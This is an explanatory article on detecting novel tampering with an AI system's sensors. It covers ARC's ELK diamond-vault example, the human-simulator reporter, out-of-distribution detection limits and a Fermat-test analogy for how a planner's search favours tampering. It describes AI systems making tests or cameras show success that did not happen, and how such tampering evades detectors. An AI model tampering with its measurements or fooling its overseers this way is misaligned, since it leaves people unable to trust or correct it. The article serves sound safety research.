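# Detecting novel tampering with an AI system's sensors, and the data this requires

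## What it means to detect tampering with sensors

An AI system that acts in the world usually gets its feedback through instruments such as cameras, software tests, bank records and audits. Sensor tampering means making those instruments show a good outcome that did not happen. For example, a coding model tampers when it forces the tests to pass while the program stays broken. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls this "measurement tampering" and counts tests and audits as sensors.

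Detecting a tampering method that appears many times in the detector's training data is ordinary classification. Researchers disagree about novel tampering, which uses a method absent from that data.

### A diamond in a vault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems doing what their developers intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that holds a diamond. Cameras watch the diamond, and a large array of actuators can stop a thief. The owner doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

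The system has a predictor and a planner. The predictor takes the camera images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the cameras will show next. The planner searches through many action sequences and executes one whose forecast looks good to people. ARC has another model imitate the human ratings so that people don't have to watch every forecast. The design is attractive because people can judge the result without understanding the plan.

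This approach fails because the diamond's location affects the planner's choice only through the predicted images. Some action sequences that end with a picture of a diamond on its pedestal keep the diamond there, others leave a glass copy in its place, and others feed the cameras a recording. The planner gives them all the same score. A commenter on *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post that presented the work, calls the basic problem partial observability. In the commenter's account, whoever labels the outcomes cannot tell good states from bad states that look good, and controlling the observation is easier than controlling everything else.

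Some notation helps here. Let $x$ be the situation plus the proposed actions, let $m_1, \dots, m_k$ be the sensor readings, each equal to 1 if that sensor reports a safe diamond and 0 otherwise, and let $y = 1$ if the diamond really is there. Roger and colleagues then define:

- a real positive: every $m_i = 1$, and $y = 1$;
- a fake positive: every $m_i = 1$, but $y = 0$;
- the trusted set: cases simple enough for overseers to be sure that no tampering occurred, so that every $m_i = y$;
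- the untrusted set: a wider range of cases, some of which may be fake positives, and nobody knows which.

For the vault, the trusted set might contain the nights when the system took only simple actions, such as locking a door. Nights when it ran a long sequence of actions that no human could follow would go in the untrusted set.

A discriminator is a procedure that tells real positives from fake ones, typically by giving each case a score. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random real positive above a random fake one. Suppose three real positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The real positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores do separate the two groups, but with the fake positives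 tending to score higher. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it requires no cut-off between "safe" and "suspicious", but it doesn't show how many glass copies would be missed at any particular cut-off.

### Why the readings are not enough

Suppose the discriminator receives only the readings. These are $(1, \dots, 1)$ in every positive case, real or fake, so the discriminator must return the same score each time. Every pair is then a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

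A real camera delivers millions of pixels instead of one bit, so clumsy tampering leaves traces. If someone hacks one of two cameras, as Roger and colleagues point out, the footage is blatantly inconsistent. But the argument comes back as the forgery improves. Once fake positives produce the same distribution of readings as real ones,

$$P(m \mid \text{fake}) = P(m \mid \text{real}),$$

no function of $m$ can beat chance, however much data or computing power went into finding it. The discriminator needs some other source of information.

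One possible way to detect tampering is to examine the AI's actions. A sequence of actions that loops the video feed differs from one that locks the door, even when the resulting images are identical. This works only if someone can understand the actions, and ARC assumes that the vault's most effective plans are too complicated for people to follow.

Other evidence may also reveal the tampering, such as what a guard sees on opening the vault the next morning. Readings from before the tampering may help too. The discussion around *Some hacky ELK ideas*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that the images after a theft can be identical to those of an undisturbed vault, even though earlier images led the predictor to expect the theft. The predictor picks up the warning signs, but humans do not know what to look for. Extra checks are worth having, but each is one more sensor, and a good enough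 plan might fool it as well. *Core assumptions of ELK*, a short analysis of ARC's problem, lists as a premise that someone can fool any combination of sensors. ARC adopts such premises because it wants methods that hold in the worst case, but actual sensors might be harder to fool.

The remaining source is the inside of the predictor.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues argue that if a predictor correctly forecasts what tampered cameras will show, the information that tampering will occur is probably somewhere in its computation, even though it outputs only images. Suppose a long, unusual sequence of actions makes the cameras keep showing a diamond after it is gone. The predictor cannot forecast those images by tracking the diamond, because they no longer depend on it. It must have worked out, in some form, what the actions do to the cameras.

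Latent knowledge is information of this kind, which a model uses internally but does not report. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report it. ARC says it has no formal definition of "knowledge" and works with a list of criteria instead. The central criterion is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that the model predicts better because of it. Researchers disagree about whether a predictor must contain such a feature for every kind of tampering it can forecast.

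The simplest tool for detecting tampering is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output). ARC describes a similar tool called a "reporter", a second output that is attached to the predictor, shares its computation, and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations where they are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly where they are not.

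But two very different reporters fit this training equally well. The direct translator finds where the predictor's internal model places the diamond and reports it in human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video and reading the actions. The two give the same answers in every situation that people understand, so training cannot separate them. When a plan would fool people, the human simulator answers "yes" even though the diamond has left the building. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

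Richer labels help up to a point. ARC considers letting a human operator tamper with the vault on purpose and label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer now contradicts the operator's label, as intended. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets every label right and still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands, such as a way of corrupting memory chips under innocuous-looking conditions. Labelled examples can rule out only the bad reporters whose mistakes the labellers understand well enough to catch. Christiano and colleagues also consider giving the operator AI assistants that extend human understanding, but they construct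 a similar failure in which the predictor may learn facts through training with less computation than any process that explains those facts to people would need.

These are counterexamples in a strict sense, because ARC drops a method once it can describe one coherent scenario in which the method fails. ARC makes no claim about how often real training would produce such a scenario.

The newest formal treatment has the same character. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, model the training set-up as a causal diagram and separate the variables that the developers observe from those that are latent, meaning hidden from them. Feedback can depend only on the former. They prove two results about an "evaluation simulator", a generalised human simulator that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe:

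1. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under that feedback, in all conditions, is the evaluation simulator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may still produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The word "may" in the second result excludes a guarantee but gives no probability. The result also covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the model or that favour honest agents for some other reason.

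### Who tampers, and who detects

In the examples so far, the AI system itself tampers with the sensors, because its planner picks a sequence of actions that corrupts the cameras. An outside party can also tamper with them. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the 2021 report, a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of video. Sensors also fail by accident. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. If the system learns of the jam and its answers are checked against another station, a capable enough system will disregard the gauge and estimate the wind from its other measurements. The equivalent in the vault is a camera that freezes on its last good frame.

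The cause matters because it determines where the evidence is. When the AI system tampers, the tampering is part of $x$, and the predictor has processed it before anything happens. When a robber tampers, the system's own actions may be innocent, and the evidence is in what the cameras recorded earlier. When a camera freezes by accident, nobody is making the other sensors match it, so a second camera will usually show something different unless both depend on the same faulty recorder. Roger and colleagues warn that one promising approach, looking for signs that a situation could have produced evidence of tampering, fails when outsiders are involved, because those signs are present both when a robber fools the cameras and when the AI system protects the cameras from a robber.

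The AI system may itself detect tampering by recognising that a plan corrupts the cameras, and then reject the plan or report it. Alternatively, an overseer may detect tampering by examining the AI system from outside, for instance with a probe. If the system describes a glass copy as a safe diamond, it may lack the information, or it may have the information and not report it. A probe can help only in the second case. ARC's reporter is one of the overseer's tools, although it shares the predictor's machinery. ARC's problem assumes that the predictor is only predicting and does not aim to mislead anyone.

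### Five levels of data coverage

The difficulty of detecting tampering depends heavily on what the training data contain. "No examples of tampering" can mean several things, and people often switch between these meanings when they argue about novel tampering.

| Level | What the training data contain | Example from the vault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean data only | The readings match the truth in every case | A guard checked the pedestal by hand after every recorded night; the cameras showed a diamond when it was there and an empty pedestal when it was not |
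| 2. Failed or partial tampering seen | Attempts that left the sensors in disagreement, or that anyone could spot | A thief loops camera 1 while camera 2 shows the empty pedestal |
| 3. Successful tampering present but unlabelled | Fake positives mixed in with real ones | On a few of a thousand good-looking nights the "diamond" was glass, and nobody knows which nights |
| 4. Other methods labelled | Known fake positives, all made by methods other than the one to be detected | The data include labelled recordings of looped video; tonight's thief leaves a glass copy |
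| 5. This very method labelled | Known fake positives made by the same method | The data include labelled recordings of glass copies; tonight's thief leaves another one |

Tampering is always novel at levels 1 and 4 and never at level 5. At levels 2 and 3, it is novel only if the method is not among the attempts in the data. Distinguishing level 4 from level 5 also requires judging what counts as the same method. For example, a sapphire copy could count as a new method or as a repeat of the glass copy.

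The predictor and the discriminator can be at different levels. A predictor trained on everything the cameras ever recorded may have processed dozens of glass copies, while the probe on top of it was trained only on trusted nights. Roger and colleagues use roughly this arrangement in their benchmark datasets, with a trusted set at level 1 and an untrusted set at level 3 that also includes cases where the sensors disagree. They deliberately leave out labelled tampering, because a label would have to come from an additional check, and they want methods that work even when tampering can fool that check too. People may also find it too hard to build convincing fake positives while still being sure of the truth. The researchers suggest that humans could supply partial tampering, which is easier to stage.

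ARC's proposals assume different levels of data in the table. The 2021 report begins at level 2, with data from a weak AI that tampers only in ways obvious to the human evaluators. It then adds a human operator who tampers on purpose, which moves the data to level 4. The follow-up assumes level 1.

Researchers interpret a failure to catch novel tampering in three ways. The first is that the system's capability is limited because it lacks data about some part of the world, and the remedy is to catch a case and train on it. The second is that the failure is an alignment problem whatever the AI knows, because a planner that searches for good-looking forecasts can find a method of tampering that it cannot distinguish from success. The third, which underlies mechanistic anomaly detection, is that a discriminator could detect tampering without examples of it, because tampering produces good readings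 through a different mechanism from the one at work when the diamond is safe. "Mechanism" here means either a chain of causes in the world or a chain of steps inside the predictor.

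## The view that missing novel tampering is a limit on capability

AI researchers usually call it a capability problem when a system fails because it lacks information or skill, and an alignment problem when the system has both but uses them in a way its developers did not intend. The label matters in practice because developers work on capability gaps anyway, without any special theory of honesty or intent.

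The clearest argument for treating novel tampering as a capability problem comes from a commenter on *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post by Paul Christiano of ARC. Christiano asks whether a predictor might forecast good-looking readings for two different reasons, a safe diamond and corrupted cameras, with no efficient way to tell which one applies. His main example is a quick test for prime numbers that a few composite numbers also pass. The commenter replied that if the training data contain none of those composites, the model fails on them only because it never had the data it needed, and that the same is true of novel tampering.

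### Etheric interference

The commenter imagined someone tampering with the sensors by "etheric interference", an effect that nobody knows about. It never fails, so the cameras never show conflicting images. A predictor trained on the recordings learns which images tend to follow which, and the images that follow etheric interference match those of an undisturbed vault.

The recordings in this example contain no trace of the interference, so ARC's reporter would have nothing to translate and a probe would have nothing to find. A better training method could recover a trace that the predictor had detected and then lost by merging "no tampering" and "etheric tampering" into a single explanation, but this predictor never received one. An honest human guard who relied on the same footage would miss the tampering too.

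The recordings look the same whether the interference never happened on the recorded nights or happened on fifty of them, so the difference matters only if someone opened the vault to check.

### Tampering by a method the planner does not know

A thief could have done the tampering discussed so far. The commenter also considered an AI system that tampers with its own sensors, and argued that the system can hardly use a method it doesn't know about.

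The design of the vault supports this view. The planner executes a plan only if the predictor forecasts good images. If the predictor has learned that cameras show what is in front of them, but nothing about etheric interference, it forecasts an empty pedestal for any plan that it predicts will lose the diamond. The planner then rejects that plan, even if interference would have hidden the loss. For a chosen plan to end in a fake positive, the predictor must make two mistakes that cancel out in the images, failing to predict that the diamond will disappear and failing to predict that the cameras will hide this.

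A longer search doesn't make interference much more likely. Suppose one plan in a million triggers the interference, and the trigger doesn't affect a plan's forecast. A billion candidate plans will include about a thousand with the trigger, but the planner won't favor them, so the plan it executes still has a one-in-a-million chance of causing interference. The chance is higher if the trigger is correlated with something the planner selects for. For example, if fast motor movements protect the diamond well and also cause interference, the planner will often cause interference without representing that side effect.

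The remaining possibility is that the AI tampers with its sensors by accident. The commenter expected that a system whose random actions corrupt its sensors would also cause many other unintended effects, which people would notice and correct. The exception would be a type of action that neither people nor the AI understand and whose only side effect is sensor tampering, which the commenter thought very unlikely. Even then, the commenter attributed the problem to everyone's ignorance of how the world works, not to how the AI makes decisions.

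The proposed cure is to catch the method in the act and train the AI on the new data.

### The equal-odds argument

Bayes' rule makes the argument about etheric interference exact. Let $z$ be some pattern of actuator movements, and let $D$ be the training data. Compare two hypotheses:

- $H_0$: after $z$ the diamond stays on its pedestal, and the cameras show it there;
- $H_1$: after $z$ the diamond disappears, and the cameras show it there anyway.

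The odds between them after training are

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_0 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)}.$$

If both hypotheses give every training observation the same probability, the last fraction equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

Suppose $H_1$ starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The data cover a thousand nights, and both hypotheses give each night's images a probability of 0.9. The last fraction is then $(0.9/0.9)^{1000} = 1$, so the probability of $H_1$ stays at 1%, and a million more nights of such data would not change it.

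Under a third hypothesis, $H_2$, the interference is imperfect. The diamond disappears after $z$ and the cameras usually fail to show this, but they disagree with one another on 2% of nights with $z$. Ordinary glitches cause disagreement on 0.1% of nights. $H_2$ also starts at odds of 1 to 99 against $H_0$, and the data include 100 nights with $z$. The probability of $H_2$ rises to about 93% if the cameras disagree on three of those nights, and falls to about 0.15% if they never disagree.

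A long clean record is therefore evidence against tampering that sometimes fails, but not against tampering that never fails. This is a problem for anyone reassured by such a record, because the methods it makes less likely are the ones that further observation could have caught.

The same arithmetic shows what fixing this requires. Suppose a guard opens the vault after one night with $z$ and finds the pedestal empty, although every camera shows a diamond. If this has a 1 in 10,000 chance under $H_0$, through some blunder by the guard, and is nearly certain under $H_1$, the single observation raises the probability of $H_1$ from 1% to about 99%. But the observation must come from outside the sensors that the method fools. The commenter accepted a version of this condition, that the AI can notice etheric tampering only if the tampering at some point fails in a way that affects the visible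 data. "Catch them in the act" is good advice for methods that sometimes fail this way, but catching one that never does would require a new sensor. How far training on one caught method protects against others is a separate, empirical question.

McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that scientists also face this problem routinely when they use machine learning to find mechanisms in observational data. Many incompatible mechanisms imply essentially the same relationships in the regions the data cover, so accurate prediction there is weak evidence that a model has found the right one. The mechanisms may still differ outside those regions, which is where a planner goes when it tries unusual actions.

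### The Gooder Regulator theorem

The commenter later conceded that the position was close to a tautology: to make a system distinguish two states of the world, someone has to supply a test that distinguishes them. The commenter cited the Gooder Regulator theorem as a formal version of this claim.

The theorem repairs an older one about regulators, devices that choose an output in order to control some outcome. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that a regulator as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates (be isomorphic to it). John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), objected in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that they prove much less. Their proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system, and it counts a regulator as a "model" whenever its output is a fixed function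 of the system's state, so a device that only copies its input would qualify. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post, adds that neither the original theorem nor the simpler repairs establish anything about what happens inside the regulator.

Wentworth's stronger version does concern the inside. The regulator first receives some information $X$ about a hidden state $S$, and stores a summary $M(X)$. Later it receives further information $Y$, which determines the decision problem that it faces. It then acts on the basis of $M(X)$ and $Y$. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* lists four conditions:

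1. The regulator makes the decisions with the highest expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to keep the early part until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later information can pose many different problems. Whenever two values of $X$ imply different probabilities for $S$, at least one possible $Y$ makes the best action differ between them.

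Under these conditions,

$$M(X) = M(X') \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(S \mid X) = P(S \mid X').$$

The regulator stores exactly what its evidence implies about the hidden state, up to a choice of encoding.

In the vault, let $X$ be the record of an ordinary night, $X'$ the record of a night with $z$, and $S$ the presence or absence of the diamond. The later problem might be whether to insure a diamond worth 100 coins for a premium of 10. If both records imply a 0.1% chance of loss, the regulator declines the insurance. If every other decision is also the same for both records, it can store one summary for both. If the record with $z$ instead implies a 40% chance of loss, the insurance is worth buying after $z$ but not after an ordinary night, so the summaries must differ.

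This supports part of the commenter's claim. When both records imply the same probabilities, a regulator that stores only what it needs does not distinguish between them, as the etheric example requires. The fourth condition also corresponds to the commenter's "test". A predictor rewarded in training only for correct images never has to make the insurance decision, so the smallest summary sufficient for its task contains only what affects the images. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader applied this to neural networks, suggesting that a network increasingly stores the information that has mattered to its performance in training so far. Wentworth called the reader's outline basically correct, but warned that applying the theorem to a particular network takes careful setting up.

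The theorem does not show that the distinction can come only from examples, because it takes the probabilities $P(S \mid X)$ as given, whatever their source. If the regulator's background assumptions imply a 40% chance of loss after $z$, its summary must keep $z$ distinct even if no diamond has disappeared in the data. The theorem also concerns an ideal regulator that stores nothing superfluous and has unlimited computation. A real network may retain details that no training task rewarded, and a probe might find them.

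### Limits on recognising unfamiliar inputs

A detector could try to work without knowing particular tampering methods by flagging any input unlike its training data. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The detector trains only on ordinary inputs and must later separate new ordinary inputs from inputs from another distribution.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which other distributions are relevant. The reason is the equal-odds argument, applied to detectors. Suppose that half of all ordinary nights at the vault are quiet and half are windy, and that a detector can observe nothing else. In one possible world every night with tampering looks quiet, and in another every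 such night looks windy. A detector that ranks quiet nights as more suspicious has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. Reversing the ranking swaps the scores, and treating all nights alike gives 0.5 in both worlds. Ordinary nights are identical in the two worlds, so no amount of data from them can show which ranking to use.

The result rules out a guarantee that covers every kind of unfamiliar input, but detectors may still do better than chance in practice. Zhang and colleagues examine a well-known failure in which models trained to estimate how probable an image is give higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to images like those they trained on. They attribute this to errors in the models' estimates, which better models could reduce.

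Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, ask what assumptions would be enough. Let $D$ be a pair of distributions, one ordinary and one unfamiliar. Let $T$ be a training sample of $n$ ordinary inputs, let $A(T)$ be the ranking that algorithm $A$ produces from it, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of available rankings. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

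$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{AUROC}(r; D) - \mathrm{AUROC}(A(T); D)\Big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every $D$ that might occur, with $\epsilon(n)$ falling to zero as $n$ grows. In words, with enough ordinary data the algorithm comes as close as anyone likes to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. The standard is relative, so a problem in which even the best detector can only guess counts as learnable.

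The two-world vault fails this test. The best ranking reaches 0.75 in each world, but an algorithm that receives the same nights in both must fall at least 0.25 short of that in one of them. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that detection is not learnable if ordinary and unfamiliar inputs may overlap and any pair of distributions is possible. This restriction does not apply to ordinary supervised learning, because its training data come from the same distribution as its test data.

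Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. They also show that, for standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Intuitively, with finitely many inputs, the detector eventually sees every ordinary one and can flag the rest. This might work for twenty on-off sensors, which have about a million joint readings. Digital camera images are also finite in number, but no archive could come close to covering them.

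Detection becomes possible under narrower assumptions. Fang and colleagues give the example of a collection of images in which the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the ordinary ones in both content and style. A good glass copy is nearly the opposite case, because its maker wants the pictures to match. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

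Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic, because such detectors work reasonably well in practice. The definition above is uniform because it requires a single rate $\epsilon(n)$ to hold for every possible situation. They also study non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of data needed depend on the case, and find that several of the negative results become positive. Eventual success is less useful to an overseer, though, when nobody can say beforehand how much data will be enough.

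All of these results concern unfamiliarity, which is a poor proxy for tampering. A detector that also examines the AI's actions might well notice that $z$ has never occurred before, but this is also true of an ingenious new way of locking the door. If the trusted set contains only simple actions, the detector will flag nearly every complicated plan, including the ones that the vault's owner bought the system for.

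### What a prior or a law of physics can add

The equal-odds argument shows only that the training data leave the prior odds unchanged, not that those odds are low or even uncertain.

Suppose a predictor has watched footage from factories and hospitals and has learned that strong magnets corrupt a certain type of memory chip. The vault's recorder contains such a chip, but no magnet has ever come near it. One hypothesis is that magnets would also corrupt the vault's chip, and another makes an exception for vaults. Both fit every recording. A common way to set priors halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description. If stating the exception takes ten extra bits, the predictor would give odds of 1,024 to 1 that a magnet would corrupt the recorder. It would therefore forecast a novel kind of tampering with about 99.9% confidence, even though it had seen no examples of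 it.

The same rule can also mislead. If etheric interference is real, but a world with it takes twenty more bits to describe than a world without it, the prior odds are about a million to one against the truth, and the recordings will never correct those odds.

Much therefore depends on how closely real tampering resembles the commenter's example. A model cannot learn about etheric interference because the example stipulates that nothing else in the data bears on it. Looped video, glass copies and corrupted chips all follow laws that also operate outside vaults, and a model with broad training may have learned those laws, including some that no human has worked out. It could then predict the effect of a tampering method that was absent from its training data. A planner that relies on the model could find that method by searching for actions whose forecasts look good. Christiano's reply to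 the commenter depends on this case.

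## The view that it is an alignment problem even if the AI does not know

Christiano accepts much of the commenter's argument. In the comments on his post for ARC, he wrote that etheric interference doesn't worry him, because an AI system that can't predict an effect won't select actions that exploit it. He worries about tampering whose success follows from the same laws and reasoning that the predictor learned in order to forecast ordinary readings.

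In the vault, for example, the predictor could learn from years of footage how light passes through glass and how the robotic arms move, even if no recording includes a glass copy of the diamond. The planner could then consider a plan in which one arm carries the diamond away and another sets down a piece of cut glass. Although this tampering is novel, the predictor would correctly forecast that the cameras will show a diamond on the pedestal, so the planner would execute the plan.

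ARC hopes that what happens inside the predictor would still differ between this plan and an honest one. Christiano asks what happens if it doesn't, and both plans pass the same calculation with nothing in it to mark one of them as tampering. He uses a test for prime numbers as a model of such a predictor.

### The Fermat test

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. Trying every possible factor of a number with hundreds of digits would take far too long. The Fermat test avoids factors altogether. In the version that ARC describes, the steps for a number $n$ are:

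1. Pick a random whole number $a$ smaller than $n$, called the base.
2. Compute $a^n \bmod n$, the remainder after dividing $a^n$ by $n$.
3. Output "pass" if the remainder is $a$.

A prime always passes. For $n = 7$ and $a = 2$, $2^7 = 128 = 18 \times 7 + 2$. The remainder is 2, so 7 passes. For $n = 15$ and $a = 2$, $2^{15} = 32{,}768 = 2{,}184 \times 15 + 8$. The remainder is 8, so 15 fails. The test is fast even for huge numbers because repeated squaring replaces a long chain of multiplications. For example, computing $2^{561}$ takes nine squarings and three other multiplications.

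Some composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) also pass for certain bases. Below 1,000, all 168 primes pass with base 2, but so do three composites: 341, 561 and 645. Testing with a second base usually rules out such composites. *Primes — Probably*, a section of an online mathematics textbook, shows that 341 and 645 fail with base 3. In *Primality Testing*, Schaeffer analyses a closely related version, which checks whether $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1. He shows that a composite number outside one special class fails with a probability of at least one half for each random base. Twenty random bases would therefore miss such a composite less than once in a million times.

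The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass the Fermat test for every base. The smallest is 561.

### Why 561 passes

The explanation uses Fermat's little theorem. If $p$ is prime and does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$.

The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three of these divide 560. So for any base $a$ that is coprime to 561 (shares no factor with it),

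$$
\begin{aligned}
a^{560} &= (a^{2})^{280} \equiv 1 \pmod 3,\\
a^{560} &= (a^{10})^{56} \equiv 1 \pmod{11},\\
a^{560} &= (a^{16})^{35} \equiv 1 \pmod{17}.
\end{aligned}
$$

This means that 3, 11 and 17 all divide $a^{560} - 1$, so their product, 561, does too. Multiplying by $a$ gives $a^{561} \equiv a \pmod{561}$, which is what the test checks. Bases that share a factor with 561 also pass. If 3 divides $a$, for instance, then both $a$ and $a^{561}$ leave a remainder of 0 on division by 3, and the argument for the other primes is unchanged.

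More generally, a number $n$ with no repeated prime factor passes the test for every base exactly when $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$ for each prime $p$ that divides $n$. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number meets it through a series of coincidences. Composite numbers normally fail it. For example, 15 has prime factors 3 and 5, and 2 divides 14 but 4 does not, so the factor 5 makes 15 fail the test for some bases. Christiano suggests thinking of the test as an instrument for detecting factors, in which a Carmichael number causes so much cancellation that the instrument detects nothing.

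*Carmichael Numbers*, a page of notes on Stanford's cryptography site, proves that a Carmichael number cannot have only two prime factors. Suppose $n = pq$ with $p$ larger than $q$. Then $n - 1 = q(p-1) + (q-1)$, so $p - 1$ can divide $n - 1$ only if it also divides $q - 1$. That is impossible because $q - 1$ is positive and smaller than $p - 1$. A Carmichael number therefore needs at least three prime factors, and each factor minus 1 must divide the number minus 1. This makes Carmichael numbers rare, with only 43 below one million, compared with 78,498 primes.

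A Carmichael number passes the Fermat primality test without being almost prime in any useful sense. It passes for a different reason from a prime, just as a glass copy of a diamond produces the right picture for a different reason from the real diamond.

### A search that returns 561

Suppose people notice that many random numbers pass the Fermat test, and form the concept "prime" to explain this. They then have a computer search for a large prime with some property $P$, using the Fermat test to check primality. ARC notes that the search may return a Carmichael number if $P$ is rare among primes but common among composites.

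The post leaves $P$ unspecified. As a simple example, let $P$ be the property that a number's digits add up to a multiple of 3. A third of all whole numbers have this property, but 3 is the only prime among them, because 3 divides every such number. Suppose the computer starts at 4, works upwards and tries every base on each number that has the property. It rejects 6, 9, 12 and every later candidate until it reaches 561, whose digits add up to 12. The number 561 passes for every base, so the computer returns it as a prime.

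The effect is also visible in the totals for all numbers below one million:

| Numbers searched | Primes that pass | Carmichael numbers that pass | Share of passing numbers that are not prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78,498 | 43 | 0.05% |
| Only those with property $P$ | 1 | 3 | 75% |

The test wrongly passes about 1 in 21,000 of all composites below one million, but only about 1 in 111,000 of those with property $P$. The share of impostors is still higher in the second row because nearly all the real primes lack the property. Someone could measure a very low error rate for the test on random numbers and still get an impostor most of the time from this search.

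Anyone who remembers the digit-sum rule for divisibility by 3 would call off the search. In the case that worries Christiano, nobody has such a rule, so the people who set the task don't know that there are almost no honest solutions.

The example also answers the commenter's point about missing data, because 561 can pass the Fermat test without appearing in the data. Christiano replied that the AI system can predict that Carmichael numbers will look prime because it runs the test on each number. It can therefore generate candidates until one looks prime, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

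### From numbers to the vault

Christiano's own version of the analogy uses sensors that show smiling human faces, and "happy human" as the concept that explains them. The same parts exist in the vault:

| Search for primes | Vault |
|---|---|
| The Fermat test | The predictor, together with the check on whether its forecast looks good |
| "Pass" | The forecast shows a diamond on the pedestal |
| A prime | A plan that keeps the diamond there |
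| A Carmichael number | A plan that makes the cameras show a diamond that has gone |
| The computer that tries number after number | The planner |
| Property $P$ | The demands of the task, including that the system can actually carry out the plan |

The Fermat test does the same calculation for 561 as for a prime, and no step involves finding a factor. The analogous predictor would use a calculation that nobody can follow to output the right images from a sequence of actions, and no step would depend on where the diamond is.

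According to ARC, this would be a serious problem if the best way to act competently is to train a sophisticated predictor and plan with it, and if all sophisticated predictors have this flaw. If some equally good predictor did mark tampering, developers could switch to that one. The planner could be a separate program, but training might also produce a neural network that selects its actions internally with the help of a similar predictor, even though nobody designed it to search.

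### How the share of tampering rises with difficulty

Let $s$ be the share of candidate plans that keep the diamond safe and have a good-looking forecast. Let $t$ be the share that tamper with the cameras and have a good-looking forecast. If the planner tries random plans until one looks good, the probability that it executes a tampering plan is

$$P(\text{tampering} \mid \text{looks good}) = \frac{t}{s + t}.$$

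Suppose that a fraction $t$ of candidates, one in a million, tampers successfully whatever the task, and that the fraction $s$ that solves the task honestly is smaller for harder tasks. The planner then needs to try $1/(s+t)$ candidates on average to find one that looks good.

| Honest solutions among the candidates | Chance that the chosen plan tampers | Average number of candidates tried |
|---|---|---|
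| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 990,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | 1 million |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern depends only on the ratio of $t$ to $s$. Tampering is the more likely result whenever it is easier to find than an honest solution.

Tests on easy tasks would give the owner little warning. If a guard checked the pedestal after 1,000 tasks of the easiest kind, the guard would have a 90% chance of finding no tampering. The owner would then have a thousand verified successes and no example of tampering to train on, and might reasonably move on to a task for which 99% of the good-looking plans are fakes.

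The owner also gets little warning from the number of attempts the search takes. If tampering were impossible, a task with one honest solution in 10 billion candidates would take about 10 billion attempts, and the owner would notice that the system was struggling. When tampering is possible, the search ends after about a million attempts on average, so the system appears to succeed at an almost impossible task after only a moderate search.

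Etheric interference doesn't follow this pattern, because a search makes a tampering method more common only if the predictor forecasts that the method will produce good images. Christiano can therefore dismiss the commenter's example and still expect trouble from other methods that were also absent from the data.

Better sensors reduce $t$, but this may only move the problem to harder tasks. If $t$ falls to one in a billion, the chance of tampering in the third row drops from 50% to 0.1%, but the chance in the last row is still 91%. ARC warns that repeated improvements to the sensors could produce AI systems that work well for a long time before they abruptly and catastrophically disempower humanity.

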